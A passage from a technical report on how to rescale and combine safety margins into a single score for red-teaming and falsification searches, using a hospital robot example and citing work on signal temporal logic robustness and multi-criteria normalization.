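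The user gives a range for every signal, and the tool works out an "effective range" for the formula:

- For a comparison such as X ≥ Y, the margin X − Y is lowest when X is at the bottom of its range and Y at the top, and highest in the opposite case.
- "Not" swaps the two ends of the range and changes their signs.
- For "and" and "or", the tool finds the part that determined the raw robustness and uses that part's range.
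- For "always" and "eventually", it uses the range at the moment that determined the raw robustness.

It then divides the raw robustness by the upper end of the effective range. If the raw robustness is zero or negative, the scaled value is 0.

Their example requires a car either to stay below a speed of 50 for the first 10 seconds or to exceed 2,700 engine revolutions per minute at some point in the first 30. Speed can range from 0 to 120 and engine speed from 0 to 4,800, so the two margins run from −70 to 50 and from −2,700 to 2,100. In one drive, the car's speed peaks at 5 and its engine speed at 1,000. The margins are therefore 45 and −1,700, and the "or" takes the larger, 45. Dividing by 2,100, the highest value that either margin can reach, gives about 0.02, which wrongly suggests a near miss, since the car stayed at least 45 below the speed limit. The effective range comes from the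 speed condition, whose margin can reach at most 50, so the scaled robustness is 45/50 = 0.9.

Peltomäki and Porres point out that a test with lower scaled robustness doesn't always have lower raw robustness, because different tests can have different divisors. For example, take the robot's requirement "clearance and motor", with 2 m and 60 °C as the upper ends of the two ranges. Test B has margins of 1.00 m and 2 °C, so its raw minimum is 1.00, from the clearance, and its scaled robustness is 1.00/2 = 0.50. Another test with margins of 1.50 m and 1.2 °C has a higher raw minimum, 1.2, but it comes from the motor, so the scaled robustness is only 1.2/60 = 0.02.

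B's score of 0.50 is misleading, since its motor is 2 °C from the limit. The formula compares the raw margins before scaling them, so the units still affect which margin determines the score. If the engineers measured clearance in centimetres, B's margins would be 100 and 2, the motor margin would determine the score, and the scaled robustness would be 0.033. The score can also jump. With clearance in metres, the score stays at 0.50 as B's motor margin shrinks from 2 °C to just above 1 °C, then drops to about 0.017 just below 1 °C. Scaling each margin before taking the minimum avoids both problems.

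Scoring every violation as 0 does little harm in a search that stops at the first violation. A search for the worst violation would need another signal, because test C and a direct collision both score 0. The tool performed about as well as the best falsification tools on standard benchmarks, but none of the paper's six research questions isolates the effect of the scaling.

### Constants taken from the tests

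When nobody knows a sensible range in advance, the constants can come from the test results. Some methods for training attacker models similarly normalize each reward over a batch of attempts.

In *Basic Principles and Techniques of Normalization of Multidimensional Data*, Mukhametzyanov recommends z-scores, among other methods, because they give every criterion the same mean and spread. He adds that about 68% of the values then lie within one standard deviation of the mean, but this holds only for roughly normal data. Margins from a search that deliberately concentrates near the limits may be distributed quite differently.

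Subtracting the mean causes a more serious problem. Over tests A to D, the clearance margins have a mean of 0.44 m and a standard deviation of 0.43 m. The motor margins have a mean of 24.25 °C and a standard deviation of 13.9 °C. B's lowest z-score is −1.60, for its motor, and C's is −1.14, for its clearance. Taking the minimum therefore ranks B as worse than C, although B meets every requirement and C came too close to someone. Dividing by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean corrects this, giving B a score of 0.14 and C a score of −0.12.

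Vector normalization only divides the margins, so a margin of zero stays zero. Over the same four tests, it divides clearance margins by 1.23 m and motor temperature margins by 55.9 °C, which gives A a lowest score of 0.08 and B a lowest score of 0.04. The divisor is computed from squared margins, so a single very large margin can dominate it.

A related method divides each value by the sum of the values. *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* (2026), which compares seven normalization formulas, assumes that no value is negative. The sum of a set of margins can be close to zero, which inflates the scores, or negative, which turns violations into positive scores. This becomes more likely as a search finds more violations. Some of the formulas also use reciprocals to reverse criteria where lower is better. Margins don't need this step, since a higher margin is always safer, and the reciprocal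 would be undefined for a margin of zero, which is exactly at the limit.

Quantiles depend only on the order of the margins. If one random test in 1,000 brings the robot as close to a person as A does, and one in 20 heats the motor as much as B does, A counts as the more extreme test. But quantiles measure how rare a result is rather than how dangerous it is, so in a hospital where the robot often comes within 0.45 m of people, a violation would look ordinary. With a fixed reference sample, every test with a margin below the sample's lowest also scores 0, so the search reaches a plateau just as it begins to find worse cases than random testing did.

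### How a safe test can reverse the order of two others

Min-max normalization gives the lowest margin in the set a score of 0 and the highest a score of 1. According to *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA*, it is the only one of the seven formulas whose results are unaffected both by multiplying all the values by a positive constant and by adding a constant to them. That makes it attractive for measurements with arbitrary units and zero points. But its results depend on the most extreme tests in the set.

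Suppose a search adds the min-max scores for clearance and motor temperature, and a lower total means closer to failure. With only A and B in the set, each has the lower margin on one requirement and the higher on the other, so each scores 0 on one and 1 on the other, for a total of 1. The next table shows their totals when the set includes other tests.

| Tests in the set | Total for A | Total for B | Nearer to failure |
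|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | tie |
| A, B and a test at 3.00 m and 60 °C | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.375 + 0 = 0.375 | B |
| A, B and a test at 1.00 m and 20 °C | 0 + 0.483 = 0.483 | 1 + 0 = 1 | A |
| All four | 0 + 0.483 = 0.483 | 0.375 + 0 = 0.375 | B |

In the second row, the new test has a clearance margin of 2.50 m, so the clearance margins now range from 0.10 to 2.50 m. B's clearance score falls from 1 to (1.00 − 0.10)/(2.50 − 0.10) = 0.375. In the third row, the new test's cool motor has a margin of 60 °C, which reduces A's motor score to (30 − 2)/(60 − 2) = 0.483. Neither new test was close to a violation, and A and B did not change.

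Decision analysts call this rank reversal. Removing an option had a similar effect in the Borda example. Taking the minimum of the min-max scores instead of their sum doesn't help either, because A and B both have a lowest score of 0 in every row.

Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, work out when adding a new option reverses the order of existing ones. TOPSIS, a popular ranking method, compares each option with an imaginary ideal that has the best value on every criterion, and with an imaginary worst case. Their example ranks four fighter aircraft by speed, range and payload. A2 has the longest range and initially ranks first, ahead of A4. Shyur and Shih then add a fifth aircraft and gradually increase its range.

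Each time the new aircraft sets a higher maximum, min-max normalization multiplies the range scores of the other four by the same factor, which is less than 1. A2 started with a range score of 1 and A4 with 0.25, so A2's score falls by more. If TOPSIS measures distance by adding up the differences, it is equivalent to averaging the min-max scores. The calculation is then the same as for the robot, and A4 overtakes A2 when the new aircraft's range reaches twice the old maximum. With straight-line distance, A4 overtakes A2 at 2.6 times the old maximum.

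In a red-teaming search, the set of tests grows with every run. If the program recalculates the constants each time, one candidate can overtake another as the most promising test without any new data about either. If it recalculates the constants but leaves old scores unchanged, it compares numbers on different scales, and a model trained to predict the scores would learn from inconsistent examples.

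Min-max scaling also reduces a requirement's influence when the search happens to find unusually high or low margins for it. With A, B and C in the set, the 15 cm difference between A's clearance and C's becomes 0.14 on the min-max scale. Adding a single round through an empty corridor, with a clearance margin of 10 m, shrinks that to 0.015. The search signal then gives much less reward for steering the robot towards people.

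Freezing the constants after a pilot sample prevents this. Several researchers have proposed adding fictitious best and worst options to the set so that real options no longer change the extremes. This amounts to a fixed operating range that someone has to choose.

### What comparisons of normalization methods found

Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis, the field TOPSIS comes from, rank options such as machines or suppliers on several criteria at once. They have studied the effects of normalization since the 1980s.

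Mukhametzyanov generated 2.5 million random problems, each with eight options and five equally weighted criteria, and applied five normalization methods to each. With a weighted sum, the five methods produced five different winners in only 32 problems, four in 4,124, and three in about 5% of problems. With TOPSIS, the corresponding figures were 189, 14,840 and about 10%. He recommends running all five methods and, where the ranking is very sensitive to the choice of normalization, using a ranking method that doesn't normalize.

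Particular problems can be much more sensitive than this. Trung (2025) combined each of nine normalization methods with the same ranking method in four cases and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The lowest correlation between any two methods was 0.948 for seven piston materials, 0.377 for eight machine tools, 0.254 for 17 metal-drilling options and −0.969 for ten sets of numbers. A result so close to −1 suggests that one of the formulas pointed some criteria in the wrong direction for this ranking method, which is a different problem from a poor choice of scale.

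*Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* suggests which options are most affected by the choice of normalization. The study applied TOPSIS with seven normalization formulas to ten options scored on four criteria, two of which had a few extreme values. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.479 to 1. Every formula put the same two options at the top and the same two at the bottom. The option that moved most was excellent on one criterion and very poor on another. Halving its score on the first, from 80 to 40, lowered it by one to four places, depending on the formula. The data were artificial and designed to make such effects visible, so the size of the shifts doesn't mean much. But the tests that matter most in red-teaming have a similar profile to the option that moved most, with one margin close to zero and the others comfortable.

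Researchers have also used simulations to find which normalization method agrees best with the others. Chakraborty and Yeh, in *A Simulation Comparison of Normalization Procedures for TOPSIS*, generated 10,000 random problems for each size, from four options and four criteria up to 20 of each. Vector normalization agreed with the other three methods most often and min-max least often. Agreement fell sharply as the problems grew. Wątróbski, Bączkiewicz and Król (2023), in *Impact of Input Data Preparation on Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Results*, ran 1,000 rounds with random problems of up to 20 options and 20 criteria, and found no such decline for the ranking method ARAS. Its rankings mostly had correlations between 0.8 and 1 regardless of normalization, while another ranking method, CoCoSo, was more sensitive to the choice.

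The two studies' findings on problem size probably differ because they measured agreement differently. Chakraborty and Yeh counted how often two methods produced exactly the same ranking, which is much less likely with 20 options than with four. A correlation barely changes when two neighbouring options swap places.

Agreement between methods is also a weak reason to choose one. Mukhametzyanov writes that "Consistency does not mean truth," and several similar formulas will agree even if all of them suit the problem badly.

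The arithmetic is the same in red-teaming, so the mechanism behind these results applies there too. The studies rank a fixed list once, though, so their percentages don't carry over. A search uses its ranking to choose the next test, so an early distortion affects which tests it ranks later. But changes in the middle of the ranking may not matter, because a search depends mostly on which tests are closest to failure. None of these studies measured how many failures a search finds, and in one falsification experiment rescaling made the search worse.

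### Curves, harm functions and probabilities

Under all the linear methods, 10 cm of clearance matters as much at 5 m as at 0.5 m. A saturating curve makes differences matter less further from the limit. With tanh(m/s) and s set to 10 °C for the motor, B's margin of 2 °C scores 0.197, while cooling the motor from 50 °C to 40 °C raises the score only from 0.995 to 0.999. The motor can contribute at most 1 to a sum, which limits how much a cool motor can compensate for a poor margin on another constraint. The drawback is that the score is nearly flat far from the limit, where a search may need guidance most. A larger s makes the score less flat there but also weakens the effect of the curve.

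Mukhametzyanov objects that any nonlinear normalization distorts the data and needs a strong justification. The one he accepts is wanting to strengthen or weaken the contribution of high or low values. Safety margins seem to qualify, because someone who cares about collisions has little reason to distinguish 5 m of clearance from 6 m. But his two methods center the curve on the midpoint of the min-max range or on the mean. For red-teaming, the curve should be steepest at the safety limit, as it is when tanh is applied to the margin.

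Experts can also draw the curve themselves. They might agree that touching a patient is as bad as a motor at 110 °C and give both a harm score of −1. They could then decide which clearance is half as bad as contact, and continue until they have enough points to draw the curve. The curve can have different slopes on the two sides of the limit, which solves the problem of the overheated motor that looked worse than a collision. It also doesn't change when new tests arrive. However, it takes time to construct, and experts may disagree about it, though other people can examine the written comparisons they disagree about.

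Estimating the probability of a violation avoids distances. The program repeats a test with small random changes, such as people walking slightly faster, and counts how often each requirement fails. Suppose clearance and motor temperature are normally distributed across the repeats, with standard deviations of 0.10 m and 1 °C. A then has a 16% chance of violating the clearance requirement, and B has a 2.3% chance of overheating. A is nearer to failure on this measure, although B was nearer with the fixed ranges.

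The probability of a violation doesn't depend on units, but it ignores severity, so a clearance of 0.49 m and a collision each count as one violation. Small probabilities also take many runs to estimate. A test with a 0.1% chance of a violation will show none in 100 repeats about 90% of the time, so it usually looks the same as a test that can never fail.

### Speech grades and disclosed records

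*Data Normalization in Decision Making Processes* (Vafaei, 2021) presents a framework that determines each criterion's data type before considering normalization methods. For the robot, the first step would single out the speech grades and the patient record, because no linear rescaling makes them comparable with the other margins.

A linear rescaling can set the scores of two grades, but the scores of the other grades still depend on the labels. Suppose the engineers set grade 2, the limit, to 0 and grade 5 to −1. Grade 3 then scores −0.33 with the usual labels and −0.42 with the labels from the loudness example. Comparisons with other requirements are even less reliable. Test D's grade of 4 scores −0.67 with the usual labels, about 27 times as far below zero as C's clearance score of −0.025 under the fixed range, but that ratio doesn't show whether D's remark did more harm than C's near-collision.

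Methods that take their constants from the tests work especially badly for the disclosed record. Until the search finds a disclosure, every test has the same value, so min-max scaling and z-scores both divide by zero. After that, z-scores give each disclosure less weight as disclosures become more common. If one test in 1,000 discloses a record, a disclosure is about 32 standard deviations from the mean, but if one in ten does, it is only three.

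A harm function can handle both requirements because it assigns a value to each outcome directly. For example, the hospital might judge a grade 4 remark to be as bad as coming within 0.30 m of a patient, and a disclosed record to be as bad as touching a patient. On the 2 m scale, these score −0.10 and −0.25. D then counts as worse than C because the hospital judged it to be worse. If the search takes the minimum, the value for "not disclosed" should be at least as high as the other scores can get, or it will mask them, as the code of +0.05 did earlier.

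This gives the violations sensible values but still gives the search no slope to follow towards a disclosure. Running each question repeatedly can provide one. A question that extracts the record in three runs out of 20 is more promising than one that never does. The same approach works for speech if the program measures the share of replies graded above 2. Averaging the grades instead could hide a violation. Four replies graded 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as four graded 2, but only the first set contains a violation.

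Engineers can also look for a graded quantity behind the yes/no result, such as the number of access checks the request has passed or the number of record fields in the reply. This quantity can guide the search before any disclosure happens. But it is a separate measurement with its own scale, and lowering its margin may not lead to a disclosure. For example, a robot might reveal a patient's room number and meal times to anyone who asks but never open the medical record.

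## Choosing the combining function

After rescaling, someone still has to choose a formula that combines the margins into one number. Dividing clearance margins by 2 m and motor margins by 60 °C gives (0.05, 0.50) for test A, (0.50, 0.033) for B and (−0.025, 0.667) for C. Two more tests help distinguish the formulas. Test N is a near miss in which the robot keeps 0.51 m away from people and its motor stays at 40 °C, giving (0.005, 0.667). In test X, the robot violates both requirements by coming within 0.45 m of someone while its motor is at 90 °C, giving (−0.025, −0.167).

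The table applies seven combining functions to these tests. A lower score marks a test as nearer to failure, or as a worse failure.

| Function | Formula for margins m₁ to mₙ | A | B | C | N | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smallest margin | 0.050 | 0.033 | −0.025 | 0.005 | −0.167 |
| Mean | (m₁ + … + mₙ) / n | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.321 | 0.336 | −0.096 |
| Product | m₁ × … × mₙ | 0.025 | 0.017 | −0.017 | 0.003 | +0.004 |
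| Soft minimum, k = 10 | −(1/k) log(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ)) | 0.049 | 0.032 | −0.025 | 0.005 | −0.188 |
| Additive rule, two margins | both positive: 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂); both negative: m₁ + m₂; otherwise: the smaller | 0.045 | 0.031 | −0.025 | 0.005 | −0.192 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | all positive: ((1 + m₁) × … × (1 + mₙ))^(1/n) − 1; otherwise: (sum of the negative margins) / n | 0.255 | 0.245 | −0.013 | 0.294 | −0.096 |
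| Signed geometric mean | all positive: (m₁ × … × mₙ)^(1/n); otherwise: −√(sum of the squared negative margins / n) | 0.158 | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.058 | −0.119 |

### The minimum

The minimum puts the five tests in a sensible order, with X worst, then C, N, B and A. It is sound, and a comfortable margin on one constraint can't compensate for a violation of another. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), robustness built from minima and maxima is still the most common kind in testing and monitoring.

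Its main weakness is still masking. It also has a kink wherever two margins are equal. A gradient-based search, which follows the slope of the score, switches from one margin's slope to the other's when it crosses the kink.

The effect of masking depends on whether a search raises the minimum or lowers it. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (Uzun, Elango and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with five requirements and smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum. When the search raises the minimum, the lowest value climbs until another becomes the lowest, so the search raises every requirement's value in turn. When it raises the maximum, the value that starts highest stays highest and the others hardly change.

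A search for any failure works the opposite way from the second case, because the smallest margin stays the smallest as the search lowers it. A search that starts from test A therefore reaches overheating last, or never, unless it restarts from other tests or explores at random.

A search for joint failures lowers the highest of the requirements' scores, so different requirements guide it at different times, provided that their scales are comparable. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* gives an example in which they are not. A search tries to get a car into third gear at low engine and road speeds by maximizing the smallest of three raw margins, which is the same problem with the signs changed. A car with its brake fully on scored −2 because it was two gears short. A car that reached third gear but exceeded the engine limit of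 2,400 revolutions per minute by 9 scored −9, so it ranked lower.

With the engine limit lowered to 2,300, a standard tool failed in all 20 runs and tended to stop early because the score no longer improved. A method that ranks candidates on each requirement separately succeeded in nine runs, but in none when the least suitable main objective was used. Because the margins were unscaled, these results are better evidence about taking a minimum across different units than about the minimum itself.

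### Sums and means

The mean has no kinks and no masking, because every margin always has the same influence. The sum ranks tests in the same order when the number of requirements is fixed. But the mean allows full compensation, and it remains unsound even after rescaling. It ranks B (0.267) as nearest to failure, then A (0.275), then C (0.321), so C looks safest even though it is the only one of the three tests that fails. C's cool motor raises the score far more than its 5 cm shortfall in clearance lowers it.

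*Aggregation methods*, a set of European Commission training slides by Caperna, gives an example with ratings for safety and taste. An option rated 1 for safety and 10 for taste has a mean of 5.5, which is the same as an option rated 9 and 2 and higher than one rated 5 for both.

Adding requirements makes the problem worse. If three of the robot's four requirements have margins of 0.5, the fourth margin must fall below −1.5 before the mean turns negative, but a collision with a patient gives a clearance margin of only −0.25. A search that minimizes the mean starts with tests where all the margins are fairly low and reaches tests like C, where one requirement is violated and the other margins are high, last.

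### Products

The product is smooth, and it limits compensation as long as all margins are positive. Each margin's influence on the score equals the product of the other margins. In test A, a small reduction in the clearance margin therefore lowers the score ten times as much as an equal reduction in the motor margin.

The geometric mean ranks tests with positive margins in the same order. Caperna scores a country 10.0 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. Moving one point from sanitation to drinking water leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged but lowers the geometric mean by 31%.

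The product misleads a search in two ways when some scores are negative. First, even after rescaling, two violations multiply to a positive score, so test X gets +0.004 and looks like a narrow pass. With four requirements, any even number of violations gives a positive product. Second, when a test has one violation, making the rest of the round safer lowers the product. Cooling the motor in test C from 40 °C to 20 °C lowers it from −0.017 to −0.025, so the search favors the change and moves away from joint failures. Multiplying judge scores that run from 0 to 1 avoids both problems because they are never negative.

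Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, give conditions that keep such rules sound. They split each margin into a positive part and a negative part, at least one of which is zero, and combine the two kinds separately. For "and", the conditions are:

- The combined positive part must be zero if any requirement's positive part is zero. The product and the minimum both satisfy this.
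- The combined negative part must be zero if every requirement's negative part is zero. Adding up the violations satisfies this, and so does taking the largest.

One of their rules multiplies the positive parts and adds up the violations. It scores A at 0.025, C at −0.025 and X at −0.192, so X, the double failure, ranks worst.

A rule can meet the conditions and still be useless for a search. If we take the smallest violation instead of the sum, C scores 0 because its motor has no violation. Chen and colleagues include such a rule and warn that it can give every test a score of 0.

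The additive rule in the table also treats the signs separately. When both margins are positive, both affect the score, but in test A the clearance margin has 100 times the influence of the motor margin. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (2019) compares an additive rule with the usual one on four examples. It also includes a constant score, 100 for a pass and −100 for a failure, which is a useful control because a graded rule that does no better than the constant score isn't guiding the search.

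### The soft minimum

The soft minimum replaces the kinks with a smooth curve:

−(1/k) · log(e^(−k·m₁) + … + e^(−k·mₙ)).

The smallest margin produces the largest term in the sum, so the sum is between 1 and n times that term. Taking logarithms shows that the soft minimum is never above the true minimum and at most log(n)/k below it.

The error is largest when all the margins are equal. With k = 10, two margins of 0.05 give 0.05 − 0.069 = −0.019, which is a false violation. A round with margins of −0.01 and 0.667 violates the clearance requirement but scores −0.010, so the soft minimum ranks the passing test as worse. Compared with the true minimum, the soft minimum biases the search toward tests in which several margins are about equally low.

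Choosing k means trading accuracy against masking. At k = 10, clearance accounts for 99% of the slope in test A, so the motor's margin has almost no effect. At k = 1, clearance's share falls to 61%, but all three tests now have negative scores (−0.453 for B, −0.443 for A and −0.431 for C). The mean gives the same order, and the failing test, C, again looks safest. As k becomes small, a large margin on one constraint can fully offset a violation of another, as it can with the mean.

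Papers on smooth robustness often use "sound" more narrowly than this report does. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a measure sound if a positive score guarantees a pass, and reverse-sound if a negative score guarantees a violation. For a simple list of requirements, the soft minimum is sound but not reverse-sound. This suits engineers who design controllers, because they can accept any plan with a positive score.

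A red-teaming program that stops at the first negative score needs the second property. Adding log(n)/k to the soft minimum provides that property but loses the first. Test C then scores −0.025 + 0.069 = +0.044. It is simpler to check each requirement directly and use the soft minimum only to guide the search.

Requirements with "or" or "eventually" also contain maxima, and the usual soft maximum can exceed the true maximum by up to log(n)/k. The score for a requirement with both minima and maxima can therefore be too high or too low. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) replaces the soft maximum with a weighted average that never exceeds the true maximum, so a positive score again guarantees a pass. *GradSTL* (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove a soundness theorem for a smooth version of STL and to verify the formula for its slope.

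### Long tests and small errors

The error bound log(n)/k grows with the number of values n, which can be large for "always" because it takes a minimum over every moment of a test. If a round has 1,000 time steps, all with a margin of 0.5, the soft minimum with k = 10 is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, even though the robot was never close to a violation.

In *SparseMax-dSTL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) propose a soft minimum whose error stays bounded for any number of values. It gives the margins non-negative weights that add up to 1, chosen to minimize the weighted average of the margins plus γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The soft minimum is this minimized total minus γ/2, and its error is at most γ/2. The squared term discourages putting all the weight on one margin, but margins far enough above the lowest still get zero weight. With γ = 0.277, which gives the same worst error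 as k = 10 for two margins, the 1,000-step round scores 0.36.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that works beside a person. The arm briefly enters a zone reserved for the person and then waits outside it. As they lengthened the task from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the ordinary soft minimum's slope that came from the moments inside the zone fell from 22% to 4%. With the new rule, all of the slope came from those moments.

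Starting from such faulty motions in a 40-second task, the optimizer typically found a safe motion after one or two updates with the new rule and after 17 to 20 with a soft minimum. The difference was smaller when counting updates until the optimizer's own score indicated success. Across all task lengths, the median counts ranged from 10 to 20 for the new rule and from 12.5 to 29 for the soft minimum.

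The experiment repairs a motion that already violates a requirement, whereas a red-teaming search usually starts from tests that pass. In such a search, zero weights bring masking back. In test A, with γ = 0.277, the rule gives the motor zero weight. Damera and colleagues call this a drawback because the solver gets no warning about a margin that is about to become critical.

### Separate formulas for passes and failures

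*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) averages the margins but avoids the false passes that a plain mean allows. It rescales each signal to run from −1 to 1 and takes half its distance from the limit, which is the same as dividing the margin by the signal's full range.

If all the margins are positive, they add 1 to each, take the geometric mean and subtract 1. Otherwise, they replace every positive margin with zero and take the arithmetic mean. For the robot, this gives:

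- A: √(1.05 × 1.50) − 1 = 0.255
- B: √(1.50 × 1.033) − 1 = 0.245
- C: (−0.025 + 0) / 2 = −0.0125

C now ranks worst. Its cool motor can't offset the violation, because the formula for failures replaces the motor's margin with zero. The score is sound because the formula for passes always gives a positive result and the formula for failures never does.

Before any violation occurs, however, the rule behaves much like the mean. The near miss N scores 0.294, higher than A or B, even though the robot has only 1 cm of clearance. This happens because the rule adds 1 to each margin, which turns 0.005 and 0.05 into 1.005 and 1.05, which are almost equal. If N loses its last centimetre, the score drops suddenly from about 0.29 to zero. Mehdipour and colleagues note that their score isn't smooth at the boundary between passing and failing. For a red-teaming search, the rule removes masking but also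 removes most of the warning that a violation is near.

Their experiments concern control, where averaging clearly helps. They planned a robot's route through two target regions, added random noise to its movements and simulated the result 100 times. Plans that maximized a soft version of standard robustness failed 58% of the time, compared with 41% for plans based on the new score. The average is higher when the robot stays in a region longer, so a disturbance at one moment matters less. These results don't show whether the score helps a search find failures.

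Power means offer a way to adjust how much compensation a rule allows. For positive margins, the power mean of order p is

((m₁^p + … + mₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

The power mean equals the arithmetic mean at p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. For test A, p values of 1, 0, −1 and −10 give 0.275, 0.158, 0.091 and 0.054. Lowering p reduces compensation and increases masking. Negative margins need a separate formula, because some powers remove the minus sign and others aren't defined for negative numbers.

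Uzun and colleagues combine a geometric mean of the positive margins with a power mean of the squared violations. They add a small constant inside each mean to make the score smooth at zero. In their comparison of five measures, theirs is the only one that is smooth everywhere, always has the correct sign and avoids masking. The signed geometric mean in the table is a simple case of their formula without the constant. It scores the near miss N at 0.058, well below A and B, because a plain geometric mean falls to zero when any margin does.

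Smoothing can also remove the slope a search needs. One option from Chen and colleagues replaces a positive margin m with m · e^(−1/m), which is smooth at zero and keeps the correct sign. But it turns A's clearance margin of 0.05 into about 0.0000000001, so a search that follows slopes gets almost no guidance just before a violation.

### Averaging over time

Averaging over requirements means that a good motor-temperature margin can offset a collision. Averaging over time causes a similar problem within a single requirement, because safe periods can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the robot touches a patient for 10 seconds of a ten-minute round, with a clearance margin of −0.25 during contact and 0.5 for the rest. Its average margin is (590 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.25) / 600 = 0.49, which looks very safe.

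*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) introduces averaged STL (AvSTL), a language that keeps positive and negative robustness as two separate numbers so that they can't cancel out when averaged. AvSTL averages only over time, and only where the user asks for it. It still takes the minimum over requirements joined by "and", so one requirement can mask another.

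The averaged form of "eventually" takes the best value reached so far at each moment and averages it over the time allowed. For example, suppose an airbag must open within 10 milliseconds, and we code "open" as 1 and "closed" as 0. Standard robustness is 1 whether the airbag opens after 1 millisecond or after 9.99, but the averaged score is 0.9 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

For "always", they keep the strict requirement and add an averaged condition for the period after it. One of their requirements is that a car must not reach fourth gear in the first 4 seconds. The car is either in fourth gear or not, so the standard score has only two values. They add "and preferably not before 10 seconds either". A drive that reaches fourth gear after 5 seconds then scores lower than one that takes 9 seconds, which gives the search a slope towards the violation. The same idea could help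 with the robot's patient records, where a disclosure soon after the tested period would mark a test as close to a violation.

They ran each version of a requirement many times, with at most 1,000 simulations per run:

| What the search had to achieve | Standard STL | AvSTL |
|---|---|---|
| Reach fourth gear within 4 seconds | 0 of 20 runs | 17 of 20 |
| Keep engine speed below 2,000 for 40 seconds | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
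| Exceed a speed of 85 within 10 seconds at low engine speed | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

In the last case, AvSTL also needed slightly more simulations. Akazaki and Hasuo aren't surprised that results for the gear requirements improved so much, since the standard scores for those requirements gave the search little information. The improvement comes from extra information about timing, so it isn't evidence for averaging over requirements.

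Arithmetic-geometric robustness also averages over the period a requirement covers. Replacing the safe moments with zero keeps the sign correct but gives short violations little weight. In a 1,000-second round, one second of contact with a patient contributes −0.25/1,000 = −0.00025. A minute spent 0.45 m away contributes −0.025 × 60/1,000 = −0.0015, which is six times as much. A search for the worst failure would rank the long, mild violation above the collision.

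Damera and colleagues measured this dilution in the robot arm's task. With this averaging rule, the moments inside the forbidden zone accounted for 2.4% of the slope in a 10-second task and 0.24% in an 80-second one. With a power mean of order 10, which gives large violations more weight, they accounted for 59% and 47%.

### Joint and severe failures

The maximum is the natural signal for joint failures, but it has the same masking problem as the minimum. Starting from test C, a search can lower the maximum by heating the motor, but the robot could meanwhile move well away from the patient without affecting the score.

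Adding only the positive margins avoids this. Violating every requirement is the same as violating "P or Q", and for "or" the conditions of Chen and colleagues allow a sum of the positive parts. The sum is 0.55 for A, 0.533 for B, 0.667 for C and 0 for X. It falls when any positive margin shrinks, rises if a violated requirement regains a positive margin, and reaches zero only when no requirement has a positive margin.

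To find the most severe failure, the search has to continue after the first violation, and the choice of function then depends on what "severe" means. Suppose that in one round the robot collides with something while its motor is cool, giving a clearance margin of −0.25. In another, it comes within 0.30 m of someone and its motor reaches 92 °C, giving a clearance margin of −0.10 and a temperature margin of −0.20. The minimum ranks the collision as worse (−0.25 against −0.20), while the sum of the negative margins ranks the double failure as worse (−0.30 against −0.25). Neither formula determines which would do more harm in a hospital.

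One falsification experiment suggests that averaging takes longer to find a first failure but may lead to more extensive failures. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, searched for drives in which a simulated car exceeded 4,000 engine revolutions per minute or a speed of 100. Their average-based score needed a mean of 56 evaluations to find a violation, compared with 35 for standard robustness.

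The worst drives it found broke both limits more extensively. But the standard score used unscaled margins, so engine revolutions, which are measured in the thousands, determined the result even after the car had broken the speed limit. Rescaling might account for part of the difference.

The table below matches functions to purposes. It leaves out the plain mean and the plain product because both can give a failing test a positive score.

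| Purpose | Signal to minimize | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | minimum of the rescaled margins | the search stays with the requirement that starts out closest to its limit |
| Any failure, with a gradient-based search | soft minimum with a large k, or signed geometric mean with a smoothing constant | false violations from the soft minimum; diluted violations from the geometric mean |
| Any failure, when a requirement is yes/no but its timing varies | minimum, with time-averaged conditions added | events just after the deadline may not lead to events before it |
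| Joint failures | sum of the positive margins, or the maximum | a margin on too large a scale dominates the search |
| Most severe single violation | minimum, continuing below zero | the rescaling decides which violation counts as worst |
| Most severe violations in total | minimum while all requirements are met, then the sum of the negative margins | several mild violations can outrank a grave one |

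## Setting weights and priorities among requirements

All the signals in the last table treat the rescaled margins alike, but a hospital may care more about collisions than about an overheated motor. Engineers usually build such preferences into a signal by weighting each margin or ranking the requirements by priority.

### Weights as exchange rates

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, examine indices that rank countries by a weighted sum of variables such as income and protected species. They argue that a weight in such a sum can't represent how important a variable is, although the usual advice, which they quote from the OECD, is to give more weight to the more important variables.

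Their argument also applies to a robot signal of the form w₁ × clearance margin + w₂ × motor margin. If the clearance margin falls by one unit, the signal falls by w₁, and the motor margin has to rise by w₁/w₂ units to restore the signal. The ratio of the weights therefore sets how much of one margin makes up for a loss in the other, and it is the same for every test. This ratio depends on the units of both margins.

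The engineers judged earlier that 10 cm of clearance is worth as much as 20 °C of motor temperature. The weights that express this judgement depend on how the margins are written down.

| Margins expressed in | 10 cm becomes | 20 °C becomes | Clearance weight / motor weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| metres and °C | 0.10 | 20 | 200 |
| centimetres and °C | 10 | 20 | 2 |
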